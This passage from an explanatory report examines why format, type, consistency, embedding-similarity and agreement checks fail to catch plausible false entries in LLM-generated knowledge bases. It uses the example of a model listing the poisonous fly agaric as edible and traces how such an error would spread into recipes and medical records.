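2. "Chanterelle, is a, edible mushroom" has the same form as the fly agaric entry and names the same kind of thing. Nothing else in the knowledge base distinguishes the two species in a way that bears on edibility.
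3. If a program's verdict depends only on certain features, and two entries share them, the program returns the same verdict for both.
4. The checks therefore accept both entries or reject both.

A knowledge base of edible mushrooms has to accept the chanterelle, so it will accept the fly agaric too.

| Output | Format | Type | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A refusal in plain prose | Fail | Not reached | Not reached |
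| "Paris, is a, edible mushroom", with Paris entered as a city | Pass | Fail | Not reached |
| "Chicken of the woods, is a, poultry", with the disjointness rule above | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "Chanterelle, is a, edible mushroom" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Amanita muscaria, is a, edible mushroom" | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The claim about the rest of the knowledge base is the most open to doubt. It was true when KGFiller began, because the schema had no instances, but a fuller knowledge base might contain an entry that distinguishes the two mushrooms, such as one about a toxin. A thought experiment shows how much a reasoner can infer from such entries.

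### Swapping the labels

Imagine a schema with the classes "edible mushroom" and "poisonous mushroom". Both are subclasses of "mushroom", and nothing belongs to both. The schema treats the two symmetrically, so any rule about one has a matching rule about the other. Now swap the two labels in every entry:

| Species | Original knowledge base | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chanterelle | Edible | Poisonous |
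| Fly agaric | Poisonous | Edible |
| Death cap | Poisonous | Edible |

The swapped version could kill someone, but it is consistent whenever the original is:

1. If the original is consistent, some assignment of sets to classes makes all its statements true.
2. Make a new assignment in which "edible mushroom" gets the set that "poisonous mushroom" had, and the reverse. Leave everything else as it was.
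3. Every swapped entry is true under the new assignment. The fly agaric is now in the class "edible mushroom", but that label refers to the same set of things as "poisonous mushroom" did before.
4. The schema's rules are still true, because the swap turns each rule into itself or into its matching rule. "Nothing is both edible and poisonous" becomes "nothing is both poisonous and edible".
5. So the swapped knowledge base is consistent. Swapping back proves the reverse, that if the original contains a contradiction, so does the swapped version.

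A reasoner therefore gives the same result whether every statement about edibility is right or every one is wrong. It processes "edible" only as a label and has no data on what happens when someone eats the mushroom. Format and type checks have the same limitation if their rules also treat the labels alike.

Real schemas are rarely this symmetrical. KGFiller's schema has no class for poisonous things, and it allows only edible things to be ingredients. If we added that ingredient rule to the example schema, along with an entry that lists chanterelles as an ingredient in a risotto, the reasoner would report a contradiction after the swap. Chanterelles would be labelled poisonous, but the rule would require them to be edible.

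A second swap doesn't need a symmetrical schema. It keeps the classes as they are and exchanges the names "chanterelle" and "fly agaric" in every entry. Schema rules normally refer to classes and relations, not to individual species, so the swap doesn't affect them. The entries now list the fly agaric as edible and as a risotto ingredient. The same proof applies, with each name referring to the species that the other used to refer to.

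Both swaps change many entries together. They prove that consistency cannot establish that a knowledge base is true, but not that every individual false entry will pass the check. One false entry among many correct ones may well cause an inconsistency.

### Would better rules catch the mushroom?

A designer could object that the remedy is to write more rules and add more facts. Take the disjointness rule, the model's entry, and an independent entry from a list of poisonous species:

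```turtle
ex:EdibleMushroom   owl:disjointWith  ex:PoisonousMushroom .
ex:AmanitaMuscaria  a  ex:EdibleMushroom .     # from the model
ex:AmanitaMuscaria  a  ex:PoisonousMushroom .  # from the list
```

The reasoner now reports a contradiction, which is an improvement. But deleting any one of the three lines would restore consistency, and logic alone can't determine which one to delete. The report would be the same if the species were a chanterelle that someone had wrongly put on the poisonous list. A person can decide by checking where each line came from, since a toxicologist's list deserves more trust than Gemma's, but the reasoner doesn't make that judgment.

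The reasoner also needed someone to enter that the fly agaric is poisonous, but the program was relying on the model to provide information about whether the species is safe to eat. If a designer already has a reliable list of poisonous species, the disjointness rule is a convenient way to check every entry against it, but the information that exposes a false entry comes from the list.

General rules can let a check catch more false entries from a few facts. "Anything that contains amatoxins is poisonous", together with a list of species that contain them, would catch an entry that calls the death cap edible, even if no one had entered that it is poisonous. It would miss the same error about the fly agaric, which has different toxins. "No *Amanita* is edible" would catch both errors, but would also reject correct entries for the edible species in the genus.

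The disjointness rule can itself be wrong. Morels are toxic raw and edible cooked, so a knowledge base with nowhere to record the preparation might correctly list them as both "poisonous mushroom" and "edible mushroom". The reasoner would report a contradiction between the two entries.

The second entry could also come from the same model. A program that recorded both of Gemma's contradictory answers about the fly agaric would have found the conflict. Comparing a model's answers with each other wouldn't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

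### Looking at the whole network

Another suggestion is to examine the knowledge base as a network of things (nodes) and the relations between them. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argues that statements can each look plausible but together misrepresent the structure of a field, and that measures of single statements miss this.

In the main test, GPT-4.1 mini reconstructed 30 entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. The program built one network from the original word lists and another from the model's. The two networks had a similar shape. Both had 28 clusters, and modularity, which measures how cleanly a network divides into clusters, was 0.932 for Roget's and 0.944 for the model's. But 71.4% of the nodes in the model's network had no counterpart in Roget's. The model's words were nearly always on topic. They overlapped far more with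 Roget's list for the same entry than with the lists for other entries, and only one reconstructed entry shared no words with the original.

Boudourides points out that the prompt and the way the program built the networks guaranteed much of the similarity in shape. He also says that a mismatch with Roget doesn't necessarily mean an entry is false. For "dextrality", Roget gives words about the right-hand side, while the model gave words about manual skill, such as "deftness", which reconstruct the 1911 thesaurus poorly but aren't factually wrong.

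The study's test on 19th-century philosophers comes closer to finding false facts. The model gave Kuno Fischer's birth date as 22 April 1824, while Wikidata, a public knowledge base, has 23 July. Across the philosophers, 73.3% of the model's birth dates matched neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, another knowledge base. But this result came from comparing individual values with a reference, not from the network analysis. The reference can also be incomplete. The model named Franz Brentano as an influence on Carl Stumpf, which counted as a mismatch because Wikidata lists only Bernard Bolzano. Stumpf did study under Brentano, so Wikidata is probably missing an entry.

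Without a reference to compare against, measures of a network's shape can't reveal a wrong name. Modularity and similar measures depend on which nodes are connected, whatever the nodes are called. If a model lists the fly agaric where it should have listed a chanterelle, the network has the same number of nodes and lines, and every measure of its shape stays the same.

When there is a reference database to compare against, network analysis can find problems, especially omissions, that checking entries one at a time would miss. Boudourides had the model list papers that cite a set of 50 publications on COVID-19. The reference database had 638 citing records, and the model recovered none of them. Checking only the 53 records the model produced would not show how much was missing.

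In the same test, the model supplied 12 DOIs, which are permanent identifiers for publications. A program that checked only whether each DOI works would have caught the eight that led nowhere but accepted the other four, which led to real records of other works.

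## Why similarity and agreement checks miss on-topic falsehoods

Some automatic checks consider an answer's meaning, not just whether it fits a schema. A similarity check tests whether the output is close in meaning to the request or a source text. An agreement check tests whether a model gives the same answer again, or whether several models give it. But a false answer can be close to the request because it is on topic, and a model can repeat it because it has learned a strong association. Both checks can pass the false statement "Amanita muscaria, is a, edible mushroom".

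### How a program measures similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A neural network called an encoder produces it. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple interpretation, but suppose an encoder used only three, for how much a text concerns mushrooms, eating and medicine:

| Text | Mushrooms | Eating | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
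| "The fly agaric is edible" | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| "The fly agaric is poisonous" | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| "Chemotherapy is an infusion" | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the top of the fraction, which for the two mushroom sentences is 8×8 + 6×5 + 1×3 = 97. The lengths of the arrows are √101 and √98, which multiply to about 99.5, so the similarity is 97/99.5, or 0.97. The first sentence and the chemotherapy sentence score only 0.16. A check that rejected anything below 0.5 would catch the chemotherapy sentence in a list of edible mushrooms, but it would treat the two contradictory sentences about the fly agaric as near duplicates.

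These numbers are invented, but Marín gives a reason to expect the same from real encoders. An encoder learns from pairs of related texts, and training moves their embeddings closer together. Texts count as related if they share words and contexts, whether or not they are true. "Edible" and "poisonous" appear in the same field guides next to the same species names, so their embeddings are unlikely to be far apart.

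Marín presents this as a working hypothesis and tests it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, each with a true answer and a false one based on a common misconception. Scoring each answer by its similarity to the question gave an AUROC of 0.365. Guessing would give 0.5, so the false answers were usually closer to the question than the true ones. Style may partly explain this, because the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged.

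Marín also found that errors were harder to detect in subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as programming. The detection rate was 56.9% in those subjects and 87.8% in subjects such as science, with 50% expected by chance. The template accounts for most of the embedding, so changing one detail barely changes the embedding. A knowledge-base entry is almost all template, so replacing "chanterelle" with "Amanita muscaria" would have little effect on its embedding.

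### The Semantic Illusion study

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested similarity checks on systems that answer questions from documents. The main check averaged three scores: the distance between the embeddings of the answer and the closest document, how weakly the documents implied each sentence of the answer, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the documents. A high average marked an answer as suspicious.

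The study set the threshold using known hallucinations. With 600 of them, for example, the program would sort their scores and put the threshold at about the 31st lowest, so that roughly 95% scored above it. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the check will catch about 95% of similar errors. It doesn't limit how many correct answers the check flags, which is what the false positive rate measures:

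| Test data | Where the false answers came from | Hallucinations caught | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Correct answers to other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

On Natural Questions, the swapped answers scored 0.49 on average and the correct ones 0.11, and a threshold of 0.47 separated them perfectly. On HaluEval, the false answers averaged 0.33 and the correct ones 0.30. Catching 95% of the false answers required a threshold of 0.06, which also flagged every correct answer. Catching 80% still meant flagging 90% of the correct answers.

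Better encoders didn't help. With the same target on HaluEval, OpenAI's largest embedding model also flagged every correct answer. A combination of two models trained to judge whether one text implies another did better, but still flagged 57% of them.

The swapped answers came from the same broad subject but answered a different question. The gap between 0% and 100% is therefore close to a comparison of off-topic output with on-topic falsehoods. It suggests that similarity checks are good at catching off-topic errors, such as the chemotherapy example, but poor at catching on-topic falsehoods, such as the mushroom example.

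Sinha also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, label each HaluEval answer "faithful" or "hallucination" after reading the source document. It missed 33% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that the embedding check would flag about 78% of correct answers if it caught as many false ones, so GPT-4o-mini did far better. But it had a source document to read, and Gemma's entry doesn't have one.

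### How far to trust these results

The study has one author and uses small samples, and most of the errors it examines come from models from 2023 or earlier. The judge evaluated 200 answers, and its reported error margin (3.4% to 13.7%) is consistent with 7 false positives among 100 correct answers. An appendix gives the false positive rate as 11% instead of 7%. For RAGTruth, the false positive rate is based on 65 correct answers. In WikiBio, 92% of the 238 texts contained hallucinations, so the 50% figure is based on at most about 19 correct texts.

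Sinha describes the HaluEval errors as real hallucinations, which is misleading. To build *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT each question with its correct answer and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT wrote two false answers, then chose the more plausible one. The dataset also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people checked for errors, but Sinha describes using false answers paired with correct ones, which ChatGPT wrote on request.

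The RAGTruth and WikiBio errors are better evidence because they came from models doing ordinary tasks. Even a 50% false positive rate would make a check useless for most purposes.

The 100% figure also depends on what the program compares. Marín got an AUROC of 0.941 on HaluEval's question-answering part by measuring only how similar each answer was to the question. So embeddings can separate HaluEval's true answers from its false ones, even though comparing answers with documents didn't. Marín suspects that this works because the false answers carry a trace of the instruction to make something up. Length may be one such trace, because the instructions allowed ChatGPT to make the false answer about five words longer than the right one.

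The same measure scored 0.941 on HaluEval and 0.365 on TruthfulQA, and neither result would necessarily carry over to a knowledge base. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detection score depends on both the detector and the test, and that natural and constructed errors give a detector different signals.

### Do better models make errors that are harder to detect?

GPT-3's errors in WikiBio were mostly invented facts, such as awards that a person never won, while most of ChatGPT's errors in HaluEval were subtle rewordings. Sinha infers from this difference that training with human feedback makes a model's errors more plausible, and so harder for a similarity check to catch.

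The comparison doesn't establish this, because GPT-3 was writing biographies while ChatGPT was following an instruction to sound plausible. Sinha also says false answers scored higher than correct ones in WikiBio but not in HaluEval, yet the study's averages are higher for false answers in both. In RAGTruth, where the models did the same kinds of task, the false positive rate was 86% to 89% for every model family.

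*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supports part of the argument, that errors closer to the truth are harder to catch. One model wrote false answers to 10,000 medical questions, and three other models had to choose between each false answer and the right one. A false answer counted as hard if all three chose it and easy if only one did.

GPT-4o, which was not one of the three, then judged answers without seeing a source. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged answers that were false, fell from 0.844 on easy errors to 0.625 on hard ones. Groups of false answers that the models failed to detect had an average cosine similarity of 0.715 to the right answer, compared with 0.696 for the other groups. The difference is statistically significant but far too small to use as a check.

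Many of these errors are also unlike the mushroom, because about 76% of the test consists of answers that misinterpret the question. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C helps patients with sepsis survive, and the answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immunity, which is true but beside the point. The category closest to the mushroom is false mechanisms, such as the claim that aspirin works by blocking calcium channels. A 7-billion-parameter model detected 68% of these. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, still uses *MedHallu*. But a single model wrote all of *MedHallu*'s false answers, so it can't show whether better models make subtler errors.

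Marín roughly compares model generations. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote false answers to 212 questions on request. Their average similarity to the correct answers was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the encoder. For the false answers that ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval in 2023, the range was 0.10 to 0.78. This fits Sinha's inference, although the questions and instructions differed. A non-expert's wrong answers to the same 212 questions were less similar to the correct answers than Claude's but about as hard to detect, so similarity isn't the only thing that affects detection.

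Better evidence for a trend comes from errors that a model repeats.

### Asking the same question again

Agreement checks rely on the idea that a model that doesn't know an answer will guess differently each time. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy. In its simplest version, it works like this:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
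2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. Work out the share p of the answers in each group, and add up −p × ln p over the groups.

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.3 if they all differ. The program flags answers with high entropy.

In one of their examples, Llama 2 described the function of a protein called stard10 in several incompatible ways, including regulating cell growth, cell adhesion and genetic recombination. Suppose ten answers fell into four groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The entropy would be 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23, or 1.28, and the program would flag the answer. Now suppose a model answers the question "Is the fly agaric edible or poisonous?" with "edible" all ten times:

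| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does stard10 do? | 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| Is the fly agaric edible or poisonous? | 10 "edible" (false) | 0 |
| Is the chanterelle edible or poisonous? | 10 "edible" (true) | 0 |

No threshold can separate the last two rows. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, and here they don't vary at all.

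Semantic entropy works well for detecting errors in general. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones. A version that treated every difference in wording as uncertainty, regardless of meaning, scored 0.691.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error. They called an error self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They then tested several checks on four models, using trivia and science questions. The averages over the eight combinations are:

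| Check | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy went from the best of these checks to slightly worse than guessing. Self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero by definition, while some correct answers vary a little, so the errors look more reliable than those correct answers.

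Self-consistent errors also don't go away as models grow. In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So a growing share of the remaining errors will pass an agreement check. This supports a version of Sinha's inference about agreement instead of similarity, but only for models of up to 72 billion parameters.

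It isn't clear which kind of error Gemma made. At KGFiller's low temperature, repeated answers would almost always match, even if they would vary at a higher one, so an agreement check would be nearly useless.

Entropy also depends on the form of the question. KGFiller asks for examples of edible mushrooms, and a model could correctly answer "chanterelle", "porcini" and "morel" on three tries. Entropy would then be high even though no answer was wrong. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues break the text into single claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measure the entropy of new answers to those questions. For the mushroom entry, the model could write "What is an example of an edible mushroom?", which has many right answers, or "Is *Amanita muscaria* edible?", which has one. Only the second would be a useful test, and Gemma might have answered it correctly.

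Repetition also gives less information than the number of answers suggests, because a model tends to make the same mistake each time. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as about 2.6 independent votes. The paper reports that prompting the model to use a different strategy on each attempt didn't fix this.

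### Asking several models

A designer could instead ask models from different companies, hoping that they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, chance would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

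Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed, so improving every model on a panel could make their remaining errors overlap more.

A later study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them, but the vote gave no way to identify which models were right.

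*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the formula above the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the items. However, the test used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

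For a knowledge base, suppose three models each judge whether an entry is true, each is wrong about 10% of entries, and the correlation between any two is 0.39, as on Kohli's panel. The correlation between pairs doesn't settle how often all three are wrong together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions by language models, fills this gap by assuming that some questions are harder than others for all the voters (the difficulty follows a beta distribution). For 1,000 entries, the calculation is then:

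1. The first model is wrong about 100 entries.
2. The second is wrong about 45 of those 100. The chance is 10% + 0.39 × 90%, or 45.1%. If their errors were independent, it would be wrong about only 10.
3. The third is wrong about 27 of those 45. With an error rate q of 10%, the chance is (q(1 − ρ) + 2ρ) / (1 + ρ), or 60.5%. With independent errors, it would be wrong about 1 of the 10.
4. The vote is wrong when at least two models are. There are three pairs of models with 45 shared errors each, but this counts the 27 three-way errors three times. Subtracting them twice gives 3 × 45 − 2 × 27 = 81.

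| Out of 1,000 entries | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| All three models are wrong | 1 | 27 |
| The majority is wrong | 28 | 81 |

Voting would remove 72% of a single model's errors if the models' errors were independent, but only 19% at this correlation. Requiring all three models to approve an entry is stricter, but it would still let through 27 errors, compared with 1 if the errors were independent.

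The correlation can be much higher. In *Unanimously Bullish*, it was 0.96 between the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent. Stock prices are an unusual subject, and the correlation may be different for facts about mushrooms.

By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This is compatible with the 60% on the leaderboard, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the larger Llama model presumably got many of the questions Qwen missed right. Tan's questions also had no fixed answer options, which left more ways to be wrong. So a second model can be a good check on the first, especially if it is stronger and from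 a different company, even though a majority vote improves little on the best model in a panel.

### Asking a different question

Ciatto and colleagues discovered Gemma's error when they asked the model directly about *Amanita muscaria*. KGFiller could ask such questions automatically, since its merge phase already asks the model yes-or-no questions about duplicates. A fifth phase could ask "Is [instance] an example of [class]?" for each entry, which would work for any schema. "Is this species poisonous?" is more specific, but someone has to realise in advance that poison is the danger.

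A direct question can help because models are often better at judging a name than at producing one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in more recent models. The researchers wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist was meant. In a simplified version, the model has to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, given a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. It may still choose Einstein because he is so strongly associated with relativity, and something similar may have happened with the fly agaric.

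Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to give only a name. In many of these errors, the model answered correctly when asked separately about the deciding fact. The study used these extra questions to diagnose errors and didn't test whether they could help correct the original answers.

Whether a second question detects errors better than semantic entropy depends on the kind of error. For the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, asking the model whether its answer was true had an average AUROC of 0.66, against 0.46 for semantic entropy. For errors in general, Farquhar and colleagues report 0.698 for a similar question and 0.790 for semantic entropy. A program could sensibly use both, but at an AUROC of 0.66, a wrong answer still looks more credible than a right one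 about a third of the time.

Errors in real conversations are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six models on finding errors in chatbot responses. The best caught 72%, and only one other caught more than half. A short entry should be easier to judge than a whole response, so models may catch a larger share of the errors in a knowledge base.

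If a check caught 72% of errors, it would miss about 30 of Gemma's 107 faulty instances. It would probably miss more, because some of the 107 were only assigned to too broad a class. For example, "Basil, is a, edible" is true, so a model should approve it.

Sinha paid about two US cents for 200 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, or a hundredth of a cent each. At that price, one question about each of Gemma's 1,422 instances and relations would cost 14 cents, and one about each of the nearly one billion triples in a knowledge base the size of FoodNexus would cost about $100,000. Semantic entropy costs more because it requires ten answers to each question and between 9 and 45 comparisons to group them.

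Asking a model a second question doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) concludes that models can detect their own errors when they reason step by step and have learned enough about the subject. For most of the North American mushroom species that nobody has tested, no model has learned whether they are edible, so a confident "yes" would mean little. A model can also reject a correct entry, as when a small Gemma model denied that olives are fruit. Asking both "Is it edible?" and "Is it poisonous?" would at least expose a model that answers yes to everything.

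Asking a different model the second question helps catch some of the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise errors from a model's internal activity as it processed an answer. Adding a second model's activity raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83, even on a question set the classifier hadn't trained on. The method needs access to both models' internals, which companies rarely provide for their best models.

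Choosing a different model doesn't help if all of them learned the same mistake. Models trained on enough old field guides could list the poisonous brown roll-rim as edible, give the same answer ten times, agree with one another, and say it isn't poisonous when asked.

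## What a false entry does once software and people rely on it

Suppose "Amanita muscaria, is a, edible mushroom" has passed every check and entered a nutrition coach's knowledge base. Several programs will use the entry before the coach's users see a suggestion for dinner, and the users will never read the entry itself.

### What the entry leaves out

A model's answer can include details that an entry cannot. If a reply describes how people in the Japanese town of Sanada boil and salt the fly agaric before eating it, a program that extracts only names and classes could record the mushroom as edible and leave out the preparation.

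A researcher can trace the mushroom entry back to Gemma through KGFiller's published replies, but a program that queries the knowledge base gets only the entry unless the designer also stores its source there.

*“经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), describes a person who picked mushrooms in a housing estate and sent a photo to the chatbot Doubao. Doubao identified them as shaggy manes, which are edible, and the person ate them and fell ill. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, responded that Doubao had also warned of a highly poisonous lookalike and strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild. If the company's account is right, a program that kept only the species name would have stored the mistake without the warning.

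The same article opens with a short summary labeled as generated by language models. The summary attributes to Li the caution that AI can't completely rule out poisonous mushrooms, but in the article Li is quoting that caution from Doubao's reply. The summary also omits Doubao's advice not to eat the mushrooms.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* covers a warning from Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, about software that transcribes medical consultations. One patient's test result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The software dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. An entry such as "Patient, has finding, demyelination" would pass format and type checks because it is well formed and names a real condition.

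A structured record can preserve uncertainty. ANSES's *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine* (2023), a report by the French food safety agency, describes how poison centres code the mushroom in each case. They enter the species if they know it, or the genus if they know only that. Otherwise they can choose a code such as "unidentified mushroom with gills", so nobody has to record a guess as a species.

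### Eleven statements from one entry

Once the entry is in place, a reasoner can derive more statements from it. Here is a small invented knowledge base:

- The class "edible mushroom" has four members: chanterelle, porcini, button mushroom and fly agaric.
- Three recipes call for any edible mushroom: a risotto, an omelette and a soup.
- Every edible mushroom is a vegan food, and every vegan food is edible.
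- Any edible mushroom can go into a recipe that calls for one.
- Any edible mushroom can replace any other.

From the single entry about the fly agaric, the program derives the following:

| Derived statements | Number | False |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fly agaric is a vegan food, and it is edible | 2 | 2 |
| It can go into the risotto, the omelette and the soup | 3 | 3 |
| It can replace each of the other three mushrooms | 3 | 3 |
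| Each of the other three can replace it | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 8 |

The three statements in the fourth row are harmless, since replacing a fly agaric with a chanterelle is an excellent idea.

One false entry produces a false statement for each broader class, each recipe that calls for a mushroom, and each of the other mushrooms, so the number of false statements grows with the knowledge base. With two broader classes, 60 recipes and 30 other mushrooms, there are 92. An error count like the one Ciatto and colleagues used would still rise by only one.

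KGFiller's schema is simpler than this example, so the entry would mostly put the fly agaric into broader classes, but one of these is "Edible", which a menu planner depends on.

### From a query to a dinner suggestion

A recipe recommender gets its options by querying the knowledge base. In SPARQL, W3C's query language for RDF data, the query could look like this:

```sparql
SELECT ?recipe ?mushroom WHERE {
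  ?recipe    ex:callsFor  ex:EdibleMushroom .
  ?mushroom  a            ex:EdibleMushroom .
}
```

It pairs every mushroom recipe with every edible mushroom. In the example above, that makes 12 combinations, three of which contain fly agaric. If the program picks a combination at random for each mushroom dinner it plans, each dinner has a one in four chance of containing fly agaric. The chance that at least one of ten dinners contains it is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

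The user then reads a message such as "Tonight: risotto with *Amanita muscaria*", to which software may have added a friendly sentence about the mushroom's flavour. The message has no link to the entry, and the user has no reason to suspect that a language model, not a nutritionist, put the mushroom on the list.

The danger is mainly to people who forage, because ordinary supermarkets don't sell fly agarics. Some foragers would recognise the red cap with white spots and stop, but the species' fame offers only partial protection. According to ANSES, the fly agaric was among the toxic species that experts identified most often in 2022 when they examined mushrooms picked by people who were poisoned in France.

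This chain of events is hypothetical, and Ciatto and colleagues don't report that any coach recommended the mushroom.

### A false diagnosis that led to an appointment

A medical case matches the whole chain more closely. Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that a patient in London was invited to a diabetes screening although he didn't have diabetes. The diagnosis came from a summary that Annie, a tool from Anima Health, had generated for his medical record.

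The patient had gone to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis. The summary didn't mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, which he hadn't had, and attributed them to likely angina from coronary artery disease. It also gave a hospital address that doesn't exist.

The diabetes diagnosis is an on-topic falsehood, because diabetes is a real disease that many patients have and that belongs in a medical record. The hospital address is a fabricated entity, which a lookup could have caught. Anyone who had checked it would have had good reason to distrust the rest of the summary, so an error that is easy to catch can help expose a harder one in the same text.

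A representative of the NHS, Britain's health service, said the practice used AI in a limited, supervised way and described the mistake as a one-off human error. This is compatible with the patient's account, since the tool produced the false text and the practice's supervision failed to stop it. The false statement passed from a model into a stored record and then caused someone to act, though the only known consequence was an unnecessary invitation. A single case can't show how often this happens.

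The patient found the source by asking for his records and reading them. According to The Next Web, Healthwatch England also found that patients are often the ones who notice such errors. Patients have an advantage because they know whether they had chest pain, whereas someone who gets a mushroom recipe has no comparable knowledge of the mushroom.

A mistake in stored data can affect many people, as has happened with older software. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites errors in how medical codes were matched in QRisk2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, which affected 270,000 people. The article doesn't attribute the errors to AI, so they illustrate only the possible scale of such mistakes.

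### A chat answer and a stored entry

A person who asks a chatbot about mushrooms sees the question, the answer and any warning. They can also follow up, for example by asking whether the mushroom is poisonous, which Gemma answered correctly. The user of a recipe recommender never sees the original exchange.

Stored answers spread errors differently from chat answers. Suppose a model names a poisonous mushroom 1% of the time when someone asks for an edible one. If 1,000 people each ask it in a chat, about ten of them will get the false answer. If a program instead asks once, stores the reply, and serves it to 1,000 people, there is a 99% chance that none of them will get the false answer and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average is ten people in both cases.

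This concentration is also the best argument for storing answers. Ciatto and colleagues could read every entry in Gemma's knowledge base before anyone used it, which is impossible with answers a chatbot hasn't given yet. If someone finds the false entry, or the first user complains, a maintainer can correct it once for everybody. The ten false chat answers would be in ten separate conversations, and correcting one wouldn't correct the others.

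Deleting an entry may not be enough, because many systems store derived statements to make queries faster. If this one did, the maintainer would also have to remove the eleven statements about the fly agaric or have the program derive everything again. The error can also come back. If the knowledge base still lists the fly agaric as an ingredient of a risotto, a program that infers types from relations will classify it as edible again. And if someone reruns KGFiller with the same model, prompt and low temperature, it will probably produce the same entry.

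It is therefore safer to add the correction as a separate entry, with a source, and have the program reject any new entry that contradicts it. If each entry also records the model and the query that produced it, a maintainer who finds the fly agaric error can check every other mushroom entry from the same reply. Copies in other people's systems will stay wrong unless their owners hear about the correction.

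### Equally common errors, unequal harm

Average accuracy counts all errors equally, whatever harm they cause. For example, two lists of 1,000 mushroom species could both be 99% accurate, with the first listing ten edible species as poisonous and the second listing ten poisonous species as edible. If 100 people act on each false entry, the first list leads 1,000 people to throw away good mushrooms, and the second leads 1,000 people to eat poisonous ones.

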